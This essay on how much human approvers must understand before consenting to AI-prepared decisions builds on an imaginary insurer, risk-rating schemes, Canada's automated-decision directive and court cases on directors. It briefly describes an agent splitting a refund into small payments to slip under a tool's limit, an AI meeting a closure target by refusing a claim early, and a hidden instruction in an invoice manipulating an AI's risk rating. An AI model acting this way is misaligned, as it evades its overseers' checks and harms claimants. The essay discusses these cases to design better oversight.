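# How much a person must understand before approving a decision delegated to AI

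## Approving work that an AI has done

Many organisations now let AI systems prepare decisions, or carry them out, on condition that a person approves first. Approval protects nobody if the approver understands too little of the decision, but demanding too much understanding delays the work that the AI was supposed to speed up. How much the approver needs to understand depends on how badly a wrong decision could affect finances, safety, legal exposure or strategic position.

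An imaginary insurer lets AI systems prepare four kinds of decision, including the settlement of household claims. A claims handler receives a request to approve a settlement for a customer whose kitchen was damaged by a burst pipe. The system recommends paying 6,200 euros for the cabinets and refusing 2,900 euros for the floor, on the grounds that the floor had been deteriorating for years. Below the recommendation are a confidence label, "high", and a button marked "approve".

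The handler knows the two amounts and the customer's name, and she may remember that the last forty recommendations were sound. She may not know that the phrase about deterioration comes from a single sentence in a plumber's note, or that a photograph in the same file shows new floorboards. The screen doesn't show that her click will send the customer a formal refusal. The insurer's records won't show how much of this she knew.

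### Delegation, approval and the loop

The system in this example is an AI agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the Australian government, describes an agent as a language model inside software that lets it plan a step, act through the available tools, observe the outcome and repeat. The software may include approval checkpoints, such as the handler's button. These limit the agent's autonomy, which is the degree to which it can choose and carry out actions independently.

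*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines intelligent delegation as a sequence of decisions about allocating tasks that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles, clear intent and a way to establish trust between the parties. The insurer has delegated preparing the settlement but kept the authority to put it into effect. Approval is the use of that authority, and the approver is the person who must consent before an AI-prepared decision takes effect.

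A human is "in the loop" when each decision waits for that person's consent, and "on the loop" when the system acts without waiting but the person watches and can step in. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, tend to move from in the loop towards on the loop as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let about 20% of their sessions run with every action approved automatically, while users with about 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. The data are Anthropic's, and the company interprets the pattern as a change of strategy. An interruption at least shows that someone was watching, but an approval shows less, because a very high approval rate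 is consistent with both careful review of good work and careless review of work of any quality.

Two human tendencies make careless review likely. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it, as when the handler sees the new floorboards in the photograph and approves the refusal anyway. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention as a person answers many approval requests, whereas automation bias can affect even the first. Good performance by the machine can make careless review more likely. According to a professor of management information systems at Drexel University, cited by Inc. Russia, an AI may work reliably for months, so an employee gets used to checks rarely changing the result. When the system does fail, the organisation still expects that employee to intervene and to answer for the error.

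### Scrutiny and comprehension

Making people look at a request for longer increases scrutiny, the time they spend on it, but does not ensure comprehension. Comprehension is the ability to say what a decision will do, what it is based on, how it could be wrong and how someone could undo it. In the kitchen floor case, a handler who comprehends the request can say that approving it will pay 6,200 euros and send a refusal, that the refusal is based on one sentence from a plumber, that it would be wrong if the floor was new, and that the insurer could reopen the claim, although the customer may have paid for the floor herself by then.

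The time a person spends reviewing a decision does not show how well they understand it. Someone with twenty years in household claims may take less than a minute to notice a photograph in the file that casts doubt on the AI's refusal of a claim. A new colleague may study the same file for half an hour and learn only what the AI's summary told him, because he does not know the exclusion for gradual deterioration well enough to recognise evidence that it doesn't apply. An organisation can log his half hour automatically, but someone has to ask him questions to find out what he understood.

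Reviewers may also come to understand less of the work even if they scrutinize it as much as before. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and held 53 long interviews. Some feared losing the skills they need to critique code, and found that producing output quickly and easily left them less time to learn. The survey did not test whether anyone's skills had declined. But a reviewer who had lost those skills could still spend twenty minutes on each change, so a log of review time would not reveal the loss.

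How much a reviewer learns from a given amount of scrutiny also depends on the field. Reid and colleagues note that in software engineering a program can verify the output and errors surface quickly, whereas in law a qualified practitioner has to assess it. Insurance claims are closer to law, because the handler has no automated test for whether the floor was old.

### Rubber-stamping and paralysis

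Approval can fail in two ways. One is rubber-stamping, where a person approves work without understanding it as well as others will assume they do. The other is paralysis, where review is so demanding that decisions stall or people bypass it. Organisations that apply the same rule to every request tend to end up with one of these failures.

Suppose an insurer's AI agents produce 900 approval requests a week. Of these, 880 are small claims and 20 are larger matters, including a change to the formula that prices 40,000 policies. The insurer sets aside 30 hours (1,800 minutes) of an approver's week to review them.

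If every request gets the same two-minute review, that may well be enough for a small claim. But nobody can learn in two minutes which customers will pay more under a change to the pricing formula, or what data the change is based on, so the approver approves it without understanding it.

A uniform heavy rule gives each request 45 minutes of review, which suits the pricing formula. Reviewing all 900 requests this way would take 675 hours a week, and the reviewer has 30. Claims pile up and customers complain, so managers let handlers approve in batches or raise the amount below which the agent needs no approval. The heavy rule then eventually leads to rubber-stamping too, even though the policy looks better on paper.

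If the insurer stops applying the same rule to every request, 30 hours is enough. One minute for each small claim and 45 minutes for each larger matter add up to 1,780 minutes. The example is favorable to the idea because it assumes that somebody has already sorted the requests correctly and that these times are long enough to understand each one. Still, it shows that the shortage of time comes largely from the uniform rule.

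### The load at one company

Anthropic's figures on its own workforce show how large the load can become. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents, which employees direct, were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* quotes the report's finding that total agent hours, interactive and autonomous, first passed human hours in March. In the research organisations the August ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*.

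*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) also estimates how long an employee would need just to read what their agents produce in a week, because hours of running time do not translate directly into hours of review. The estimate assumes 0.75 words per token (the unit of text in which language models work) and a reading speed of 250 words a minute.

| Department | Hours to read one week of agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
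|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

At the assumed speed, a person would read more than six million words in 424 hours. A week has 168 hours, so an engineer who read day and night for a week would get through well under half of them.

The estimate is too high a measure of the review approvers should do in one respect, because much of an agent's output is intermediate work that no approver needs to see. It is too low in another, because it assumes a reading pace of 250 words a minute, and checking a contract clause against its source is slower. The legal department's 26 hours may be harder to reduce than the engineers' 424, since engineers can use automated tests for part of the checking.

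Business Today reports that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, makes the weaker claim that waiting for people causes 80% of session delays. Hochstein takes the report to mean that agents spend more time waiting than working, which fits the stronger claim. People hold up the agents in both accounts, and Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck for agent output. Employees have responded by monitoring their agents and building tools to see what they are doing, which the report calls meta-work. According to Business Today, meta-work rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

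In Hochstein's account, an engineer at Anthropic compared the agents to children who ask for help opening a juice box with as much alarm as if they had cut a finger. If every request sounds equally urgent, the approver cannot tell from the request which one deserves the 45 minutes.

All this evidence comes from one unusual company. Anthropic makes the agents it uses, and NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* notes that it tripled in size within a year. Two of the Anthropic report's four authors are economists on its staff, and the authors caution that much of the rest of the economy cannot copy its practices. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) drew on interviews with people at 58 businesses that use Claude. They said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it, so the reshaping of jobs is not confined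 to Anthropic. But these businesses are all Anthropic's customers, and interviews with them cannot establish how many agent hours a typical insurer should expect for each human hour. The insurer should treat six to one as an extreme case, but take the reading problem more seriously, because an employee's reading speed stays the same however many agents the company runs.

### Matching comprehension to the stakes

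An organisation should therefore require an approver to understand more when an error could do more harm, because approvers have limited attention. An hour spent understanding the pricing formula could prevent a mistake on 40,000 policies, while the same hour spent on a single kitchen floor could save at most a few thousand euros. So the insurer should require much more understanding of the formula than of the floor, subject to any legal minimum.

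There are two difficulties with this. The first is circularity, because an approver has to understand something about a decision before she can tell how much is at stake in it. The agent's own signals will not help her much if the engineer's remark about juice boxes holds elsewhere. The insurer can get around this by rating kinds of decision in advance, so that any change to a pricing formula counts as high stakes before anyone has read it. The second difficulty is that small errors add up. If the agent misreads the exclusion for gradual deterioration in the same way across hundreds of claims, the total cost may exceed that of any single large mistake. Light review of each claim is therefore safe only if somebody has understood the policy and limits under which the agent handles all such claims. Approving the policy and limits instead of each case is rule approval.

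The scheme of levels that puts the principle into practice is one workable way to combine published research and guidance. It is not an established standard, though similar frameworks exist. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe tasks by traits that include criticality, or how severe the consequences of failure would be, and reversibility. Their framework calls for stricter controls on executing a trade or deleting a database than on drafting an email. They hold that oversight should adapt to the task. Fixed checkpoints can be enough in stable conditions, while uncertain conditions need people to step in when a case escalates. They also ask how many agents one expert can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate, and they accept that critical tasks may justify more expensive oversight.

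Tomašev and colleagues' most distinctive proposal is that engineers build in "dynamic cognitive friction", so that an agent detects when a permitted request is ambiguous in its context and either challenges it or asks a human to verify it. The proposal addresses what organisation theorists call the zone of indifference, the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without critical thought. In a long chain of delegation, a small misunderstanding can pass from agent to agent because each one complies. Human approvers have a zone of indifference too. A handler who has approved forty sound recommendations will also approve a verification request that falls within hers, without thinking critically about it.

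Guidance on overseeing AI agents similarly scales human intervention to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Both approaches mainly adjust when an organisation involves a person, rather than what that person must know. Tomašev and colleagues come closest to requiring knowledge when they discuss trust. They say that a human who delegates to an agent needs either an accurate mental model of how the system performs or readable information about its capabilities. This is knowledge of the agent's general record, so a handler may know that the agent is right about 98 floors in 100 and still not know whether it is right about this one.

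If the insurer adopted all of these triggers, the change to the pricing formula would rightly go to a person, because it is consequential and hard to reverse. But that person might be a marketing manager who reads the file for 45 minutes and approves it. None of the triggers requires her to be able to say whose premiums will rise, what data the agent used, what would show the formula to be wrong, or how the insurer could restore the old prices. An understanding level adds that requirement by setting how much the approver must understand for a given level of stakes.

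## Rating what is at stake

Before an organisation can decide how much an approver must understand, it has to rate how much harm a wrong decision could do. Before any requests arrive, it gives each kind of decision a stakes level from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest).

The insurer from the kitchen floor case has 500,000 customers, takes in 800 million euros a year in premiums and makes a profit of about 50 million euros in a normal year. Its AI systems prepare these decisions:

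- A: refunds of up to €100 on household policies, for example for an emergency locksmith (2,000 a day)
- B: changes to production software, meaning the programs that customers and staff are using (40 a day)
- C: refusals of disability claims, from people who say that they can no longer work and ask for a monthly benefit (30 a day)
- D: entry into the insurance market of another country, at a cost of €40 million (once)

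The kitchen settlement is also household business, but at 6,200 euros it is far above the limit for A and would need its own rating.

### The rating procedure

The raters take one kind of decision at a time and ask what would happen if the AI got it wrong and nobody corrected the error. They score four harms separately, using a table of examples that the company has agreed in advance. The insurer's table might look like this:

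| Score | Financial | Safety | Legal | Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under €10,000 | Inconvenience | A complaint | None that anyone would notice |
| 2 | €10,000 to €500,000 | Minor injury or short hardship | A lawsuit by one customer | A bad quarter in one line of business |
| 3 | €500,000 to €10 million | Serious injury or loss of a livelihood | An investigation by the regulator | Lasting loss of position in one line of business |
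| 4 | Over €10 million | Death | Loss of the licence to sell insurance | A threat to the company's independence |

The amounts suit a company with a profit of 50 million euros, and a smaller company would set them lower. The insurer counts a customer's lost livelihood under safety because a wrongly refused claim appears as a saving in its accounts.

The highest of the four scores becomes the provisional level. The raters then ask four more questions, each of which can have a bad answer:

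- Reversibility: is the decision impossible to undo, or would undoing it cost about as much as the error?
- Time until someone notices: could the error stay hidden for more than a month?
- People affected: does a single decision affect more than 1,000 people?
- Novelty: does the company lack comparable decisions whose results it knows?

Two or more bad answers raise the level by one, unless all four harms score 1. A trivial error does not become serious by being permanent or hidden. The level falls by one only if there are no bad answers and the company would both notice the error and fully undo it within a day. Lowering a level is harder than raising it because letting a harmful decision through with little review is worse than wasting an approver's time.

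| Decision | Financial | Safety | Legal | Strategic | Highest | Adjustment | Stakes level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: refund up to €100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | None | 1 |
| B: software change | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Down one | 2 |
| C: disability refusal | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | None | 3 |
| D: market entry | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Already at the top | 4 |

A has two bad answers. Few customers complain about receiving too much money, so an overpayment could stay hidden for years. Reclaiming it could also cost more than the insurer would get back. A still stays at level 1 because all four of its harms score 1.

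B starts at 3 because a faulty change could stop the claims system for days. The insurer's engineers release each change to 500 customers first, watch for faults, and can restore the previous version within minutes, which brings the level down to 2. The lower level applies only to changes released this way. A change that permanently deletes customer records stays at 3 because restoring the old program would not bring the records back.

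C is the hardest of the four to rate. It rates badly on the time until someone notices a mistake, because a claimant who never appeals may never learn that the refusal was wrong. The raters treat the refusal as reversible because the insurer can reopen a claim and pay the missing months with interest, and it pays a provisional benefit while an appeal is open. A rater who pictured a claimant selling her home before the money arrived would call the refusal irreversible and rate C at level 4. The raters should record this disagreement next to the rating, because the case for level 3 would largely disappear if the insurer stopped paying the provisional benefit.

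C also covers only refusals. The insurer rates payments separately because if the AI wrongly recommends paying a disability claim, the insurer loses money but no claimant loses an income.

### Why the highest score governs

The average of C's four scores is 2, which would put a disability refusal on the same level as a routine software change. The average is low because the refusal poses no strategic threat to the insurer, but the claimant has still lost her income. D's average is only 2.5, although the insurer could lose most of a year's profit. Most serious decisions are dangerous in one or two ways and harmless in the others, so averaging the scores understates the danger.

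Using the highest score also has drawbacks. It treats a decision that scores 3 on all four harms the same as one that scores 3 on a single harm. It also tends to push ratings up over time, since any one rater who can imagine a serious harm can raise the level. If half of the insurer's decisions ended up at level 4, approvers would have no time to give any of them a level 4 review. The table of examples limits this drift if a rater who wants to give a 3 has to point to an example in the table and explain how the error would lead to it.

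### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government launched a four-level scheme of this sort in 2019. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments that use software to make or support administrative decisions, meaning those that can affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers about 97 institutions, and a system is within scope even if an officer makes the final decision. It does not cover private insurers. Mabkhout (2026) explains in *Directive* that directives of this type are internal administrative rules, and that breaking one leads to administrative consequences, not judicial ones. The Canadian scheme is still a useful model for the insurer because the government publishes the questionnaire under an open licence.

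The questionnaire, described in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning the measures that reduce risk. The risk questions cover six areas:

| Area | Examples of what the questions cover | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, need for new legal authority | 10 | 22 |
| System | What the system can do and who developed it | 9 | 17 |
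| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs, whether it learns in use | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | The kind of decision and the line of business | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Rights, health, economic interests, reversibility, duration | 20 | 52 |
| Data | Personal information, security classification, accuracy | 16 | 55 |
| Total | | 65 | 169 |

The points add up to a raw impact score. The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points, and a department that earns at least 80% of them (62 points or more) may deduct 15% from its raw score. A project with 95 raw points is at 56% of the maximum, which is level III. With the deduction it has 80.75 points, or 48%, and drops to level II. The level determines which safeguards the department must put in place. Carrying out those safeguards does not lower the level, which only a new assessment can change.

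The Government of Canada's draft amendments, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), describe the levels as follows. The score ranges are from the current questionnaire.

| Level | Score | Effects of the decision | Human involvement | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25%  | Little or none, easily reversible, brief | The system can decide alone; people check its quality and can override it | Assistant Deputy Minister |
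| II | 26–50% | Moderate, likely reversible, short-term | As for level I | Assistant Deputy Minister |
| III | 51–75% | High, difficult to reverse, potentially ongoing | People review the output for accuracy and appropriateness, and a person makes the final decision | Deputy Head |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible, perpetual | As for level III | Treasury Board |

An Assistant Deputy Minister is a senior official, a Deputy Head runs a whole department, and the Treasury Board is a committee of ministers. The draft dates from November 2024. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* records that the amended directive followed on 24 June 2025, so the final wording may differ from the table. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* already allowed systems at levels I and II to decide without direct human involvement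 and required a person to make the final decision at levels III and IV. The draft added the duty to review for accuracy and appropriateness, and specified which official must approve even the systems at levels I and II.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* give a system that manages the workload in employment insurance a raw score of 30 and a low rating, level I, based on an earlier version of the questionnaire. At that level, the department did not have to get a peer review or notify clients that it was using the system.

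In Canada's scheme, human involvement changes only once, between levels II and III, while the rank of the official who approves the system rises more gradually. That official gives a rule approval, since she approves the system and its limits before it handles any case. According to the draft, staff at levels III and IV must also have recurring training that includes the technical side of the system, but this gives them general knowledge of the system, not of the case in front of them.

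The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends the same principle without a scoring system. EDPS (2026) calls for more formal, robust and fail-safe oversight where data processing is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk, and accepts lighter approaches where the risk is lower.

The insurer should copy Canada's levels but not its method of adding up points. A system that scored the maximum on every question about the decision and its impact, and zero in the other four areas, would have 60 of 169 points, or 36%. That would put it at level II, where it could decide without a person. This case is artificial, because a real system with such severe effects would almost certainly collect points for its data and design too. But it shows that a sum, like an average, can be low even when the potential harm is severe.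 The data questions can even contribute more points than the impact questions. Adding all the areas together makes some sense for Canada, which also uses the score to decide on peer review and public notices, but the insurer wants to know only how much harm an error could do.

Unknown answers cause a similar problem. Under the instructions, departments select the option with the lowest score when they do not know the answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But it is not cautious for risk questions, since a department that has not found out how long the harm would last may get a lower rating than one that has. For risk questions, the insurer's raters should instead use the highest plausible score until somebody finds out the answer.

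### Who should rate

Neither the manager who runs the refund service nor the legal department should rate the stakes alone. The manager wants refunds to go out quickly, and so has a reason to rate them low. The legal department has a reason to rate everything high, because it will have to answer for a lawsuit but not for a backlog of unpaid claims. The Government of Canada recommends a team with several kinds of expertise, and requires departments to consult their lawyers before they develop or buy a system. For C, the insurer's team might consist of a claims specialist, a doctor, a lawyer, an engineer who knows the system and someone from the complaints department, who hears from claimants after a refusal.

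Team members should score separately before they compare results, because otherwise everyone may adopt the most senior person's score. If two members differ by one point, the higher score can stand until there is evidence for the lower. A difference of two points suggests they are imagining different errors, so they need to describe the error again before they score it. Approvers who will work under the rating should also have a say, since they know what goes wrong in practice, but they should not be able to lower a level because their queue is long.

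Someone outside the team can then check the result. Canadian departments must have projects at levels II, III and IV peer reviewed, and the guide by the Government of Canada (2025) requires at least one expert at levels II and III. Under the draft amendments, reviewers would examine the impact assessment as well as the system, so a department could not choose a convenient level for its project without review.

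A rating also goes out of date. Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before the system goes into use, to check that they built what they had assessed. Under the guide on the directive's scope, an older system can come under the directive as if it were new if the group of clients it affects changes or if it is used for a related service, but not because of routine maintenance or security patches. The insurer could apply the same test and require the team to rate A again if it raised the refund limit from 100 to 500 euros or extended refunds to motor policies.

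The AI that prepares a decision can also rate its stakes, and it can do this for every case, which no team has time to do. But its rating cannot be the only one, because the misunderstanding that leads to a wrong decision may also lead to a wrong rating. If the AI recommends the refusal because it overlooked the photograph of new floorboards, it will rate the refusal as routine for the same reason. Someone could also manipulate the rating through the files the AI reads. For example, a repair firm could include an instruction in its invoice to treat the payment as low risk, and the AI might follow it.

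The insurer can avoid both problems by letting the AI raise a level but never lower one. If the AI notices that a refund request mentions an injured child, it can send the case to a person even though refunds are level 1. The insurer also needs to check how often the AI raises a level. If it did so for a third of refunds, approvers would get more than 600 extra cases a day and would soon stop taking its warnings seriously.

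### Spending limits and reversible decisions

Most companies already rate decisions in a simple way, with spending-authority limits that set the most each rank of employee may commit. A team leader at the insurer might be able to approve 5,000 euros, a department head 100,000 and the chief financial officer 2 million, with anything larger going to the board. These limits work well because everyone knows the amount before reading the file and can hardly dispute it.

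But spending limits only measure money going out. They would correctly send D to the board, but they would let the most junior employee approve a disability refusal, because it commits no money. The same is true of a software change that could stop the claims system. The insurer can therefore use its spending limits as a minimum. A payment above a limit still needs the higher signature, but being below the limit does not lower a payment's stakes level. The limits also determine only who signs, not what that person has to understand.

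Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, proposed a different test in his 2015 letter to shareholders, based on whether a decision can be reversed. He said that people should make irreversible or nearly irreversible decisions, which he called one-way doors, slowly and carefully, after consulting others. He said that an individual or a small group with good judgment can make reversible decisions, which he called two-way doors, quickly, because they can undo them. He complained that large organisations use the slow process for both, which makes them slow, averse to risk and reluctant to experiment. He added that companies that habitually use the quick process for irreversible decisions tend to fail before they grow large.

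These are the same problems as paralysis and rubber-stamping. The distinction explains why B is only level 2 despite the damage that a faulty change could do, but it is not enough to rate decisions by. A company can reverse a wrong decision only if somebody notices that it was wrong. The insurer's engineers find out about a faulty change within minutes, while a claimant who accepts a wrong refusal may never give the insurer a reason to look again. Reversing a decision can also cost more than it is worth. The insurer has the right to reclaim a 40-euro overpayment, but writing to the customer and handling her reply would cost more than 40 euros, so in practice the payment is final. It is still level 1, because an irreversible decision needs a high level only if it could also do a lot of harm.

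### When ratings of single decisions mislead

The procedure so far rates one decision at a time, which can make the stakes look smaller than they are, most clearly when many similar decisions share one error. Suppose the AI misreads a clause in the household policy and overpays 5% of refunds by 40 euros each. That is 100 overpayments a day, or 4,000 euros. If nobody notices for 250 working days, the insurer loses a million euros, even though every refund was rated level 1. Twenty human clerks are unlikely to misread the same clause in the same way, so their errors partly cancel out, and sooner or later two of them disagree. With a single AI, there may be no disagreement to reveal the problem.

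The insurer should therefore rate the rule for refunds separately from the refunds. To score its financial harm, the raters multiply the loss per error by the number of errors a day and by the number of days until someone would notice. Here that gives one million euros, which scores 3. Because this figure already includes the number of cases and the delay, the raters do not count those two questions again, and the rule for A stays at level 3. If a weekly sample of refunds would catch the error within five working days, the loss would be 20,000 euros and the score would be 2. The rule needs approval at its own level, while each refund stays at level 1. Working out how much review is worth paying for belongs to a later step, because the expected-loss calculation also needs error rates.

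People can also keep a decision below a threshold by splitting it. A manager who does not want to take the market entry to the board could present it as twenty contracts of 2 million euros. The chief financial officer alone could approve each one, and each would score 3 on financial harm instead of 4. An AI agent might do the same without intending to avoid review. If its payment tool rejects anything above 100 euros and it has to refund 380, it may try four payments of 95 and succeed. The remedy is to add up related payments or commitments before rating them. The insurer's software could total all payments to the same customer for the same event over 30 days, and all commitments for the same project regardless of date, and apply the limits to the total. Somebody still has to define what counts as one event or one project, and it should not be someone who benefits from a narrow definition.

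A chain of minor steps is harder to detect, because nobody divides anything up and each step really is small. Before the board considers D, the AI chooses which countries to compare, leaves out a competitor whose figures look unreliable, assumes the market will grow by 6% a year and writes a four-page summary. A junior analyst approves each step as a level 1 or 2 research task. By the time the board votes, these choices may have made entry look like the only sensible option, and the directors never see the alternatives that dropped out.

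Under Canada's guide on the scope of its directive, a decision is partly automated if a system makes one or more decisions in a series that contribute to the final one. This includes systems that only summarise a client's information for the officer who decides. The guide excludes clerical work, such as checking that a form has no empty fields, and calculations with published prices and formulas. The insurer could similarly give any step that involves judgment the level of the final decision it contributes to. Leaving out the competitor would then be a level 4 step, but adding up the costs would not. Whoever approves the market entry would have to know about the omitted competitor and the 6%, though the board would not have to approve every research task as it happens.

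### The case against risk matrices

Many companies rate risks with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side, severity on the other, and a colour or label in each cell. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox analysed these grids mathematically and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. It can give the same rating to risks of very different size, and can even rate the smaller of two risks higher. He concluded that when severe harms are less likely than mild ones, as they often are, decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random ones.

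A risk matrix can rate the smaller of two risks higher. For example, a matrix for losses of up to a million euros might divide likelihood at 50% and loss at 500,000 euros. It labels a risk "low" if both values are below their dividing lines, "medium" if one is above and "high" if both are. A 35% chance of losing 400,000 euros is then low, and a 15% chance of losing 600,000 is medium. But the expected loss, which is the likelihood multiplied by the amount, is 140,000 euros for the first and 90,000 for the second, so a manager who trusted the labels would spend her time on the smaller risk.

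The insurer's stakes levels avoid this error because they describe how much harm a wrong decision could do and leave out how likely one is. The insurer has to find out separately how often the AI is wrong before it can use the levels to calculate how many minutes of review a decision needs.

Cox's other criticisms do apply to the stakes levels. Financial score 2 covers 10,000 to 500,000 euros, so two decisions on the same level may differ by a factor of 50. At the boundary, one extra euro can move a decision up a level. The scores also depend on judgment, and Cox argued that nobody can categorise severity objectively when the consequences are uncertain. Two careful teams could disagree about C, as the argument over the claimant's home showed. Agreed examples and separate scoring make such disagreements visible but do not settle them.

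Despite this criticism, the insurer can use the levels to sort its decisions into four groups with different requirements for the approver, which is all it needs them for. The levels only have to separate a refund from a disability refusal, and a disability refusal from a market entry, and these differences are large enough to be clear on a coarse scale. The levels are too coarse to rank the decisions from most to least dangerous, and the insurer should not average them in a report to the board or use them to choose between two decisions on the same level. Where it has reliable figures for losses and error rates, it should calculate with those instead. For a decision close to a boundary, the insurer can choose the higher level and accept some unnecessary review, or it can measure the harm more exactly. The law may also require more human review of C than level 3 does, in which case the law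 takes precedence over the insurer's rating.

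## What the approver must understand at each level

The insurer can use a stakes level to judge how much harm a wrong decision could do, but not to determine what an approver must know before consenting. A claims handler with a queue of disability refusals needs to know which parts of a refusal she must understand herself and which she can leave to other people, and an instruction to "review carefully" does not specify which is which.

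### Six things to understand

Suppose that one of the refusals in decision C concerns a bus driver who has not worked since an operation on his back. His policy would pay him 1,400 euros a month, and the AI recommends refusing the claim. The handler could understand six things about this recommendation:

- Effect: the driver will receive a formal refusal and no monthly benefit.
- Purpose: the policy is there to replace the income of people who can no longer do their work.
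- Evidence: a doctor who examined the driver once wrote that he can sit for four hours at a time.
- Judgement calls and their alternatives: the AI gave this report more weight than the letters from the driver's surgeon, and it took "unable to work" to mean unable to do any job, when it could have meant unable to drive a bus.
- Possible errors: the doctor may have examined the driver before a second operation.
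- Reversal: the insurer can reopen the claim and pay the missing months with interest, but only if the driver appeals or somebody notices the mistake.

Purpose is on the list because an AI can follow its instructions and still defeat the reason for them. If the insurer tells it to close files within ten days, it can meet that target by refusing the driver's claim before his surgeon has replied. A handler who knows only the target will see a file that closed on time, but if she keeps in mind what the policy is for, she will ask why the AI didn't wait for the surgeon's reply.

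Judgement calls are the hardest of the six to see, because a finished recommendation rarely lists the options the AI dropped. The driver's file might contain the line "claimant can perform sedentary work", which looks like a medical finding but is also a choice about what the policy means. A handler could check every fact the AI cites, find them all correct, and still approve a wrong refusal.

### The case and the system

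All six of these are about the case. The handler can also know things about the AI system itself, such as how often its refusals turn out to be wrong, which documents it tends to misread and when somebody last tested it. A good general record does not show that the AI is right about this driver, and the handler may know his file thoroughly without knowing that the AI regularly confuses examination dates with report dates.

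Someone who approves a single refusal mainly needs to understand the case, plus a few facts about the system that help her know where to look for mistakes. Someone who approves a rule has no single case to study, so she mostly needs to understand the system. Neither needs to know how a language model computes its output. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) compares this to trusting a person, which doesn't require understanding their neural processes. It also cites evidence that people can decide better with AI when they focus on outputs they can observe and act on.

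*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people who feel they understand a device may have asked themselves how to operate it, which is an easier question than how its mechanism works. The paper gives the example of someone who is trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker and asks "How does this work?" He wants to know which button to press, not how short-range radio works. A handler who has used the claims screen for a year could likewise mistake knowing how to use it for understanding the AI behind it.

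A good explanation of one case can also mislead the handler about the rest. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) cites Collaris and colleagues' argument that simplified explanations of single outputs can lead people to overestimate how well they understand a model's behaviour. After reading a clear account of why the AI refused the bus driver, the handler may believe she knows how it treats back injuries, when she has only learned how it described one of them.

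### What a signature certifies in older law

Courts were deciding what people should know before approving other people's work long before AI did any of it. The leading cases concern company directors and patients. They show what sort of ignorance judges have refused to excuse, though they do not bind a claims handler.

In 2007 the directors of Centro, an Australian property group, approved annual reports with large omissions. One of the group's two listed businesses had classed about 1.5 billion dollars of short-term debt as long-term and had not disclosed guarantees of about 1.75 billion US dollars given after the financial year ended. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey*, Justice Middleton (2011) called the directors intelligent, experienced and conscientious, but found that they had breached their duty of care. They knew about these debts and guarantees, or should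 have known, and would have questioned the accounts if they had read them with that knowledge in mind.

Middleton allowed directors to delegate the preparation of the accounts and did not expect them to have "infinite knowledge or ability". But each director has to read, understand and focus on the accounts before adopting them, and compare them with what he or she already knows about the company. The same division works when an AI prepares a refusal. The handler does not have to redo the assessment, but if she knows from other claims that the examining doctor rarely spends more than ten minutes with a patient, she has to consider that when reviewing the driver's file.

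The best-known American case, *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), concerned a decision much like D. In September 1980 the board of Trans Union, a company that leased railway cars, agreed to sell the company for $55 a share, about $690 million. A majority of the Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors had been grossly negligent. They had met at a day's notice, and most of them did not know what the meeting was about. The chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, spoke for twenty minutes, and the directors had no documents on the sale in front of them. They approved it after about two hours. Van Gorkom signed the merger agreement that evening, and neither he nor any other director had read it.

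The directors were experienced. Four of the five from outside the company were chief executives, the fifth had run a business school, and all of them knew Trans Union well. But they did not know how the price had been set. Van Gorkom had proposed $55 to the buyer himself, based on what a buyer could pay off with borrowed money and the company's own cash. Nobody had separately worked out what the company was worth. The finance director told the board that his studies were not a valuation, although he thought $55 was at the beginning of the fair range. The offer was well above the market price of about $38, but the court held that this premium alone did not show that the offer was fair.

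An AI can produce a number of this kind without anyone intending to mislead. If the insurer asks it what market share the company would need to earn back its 40 million euros, the AI may present the answer three pages later as the share the company expects to win. A director can only catch this by finding out what the AI was asked to calculate.

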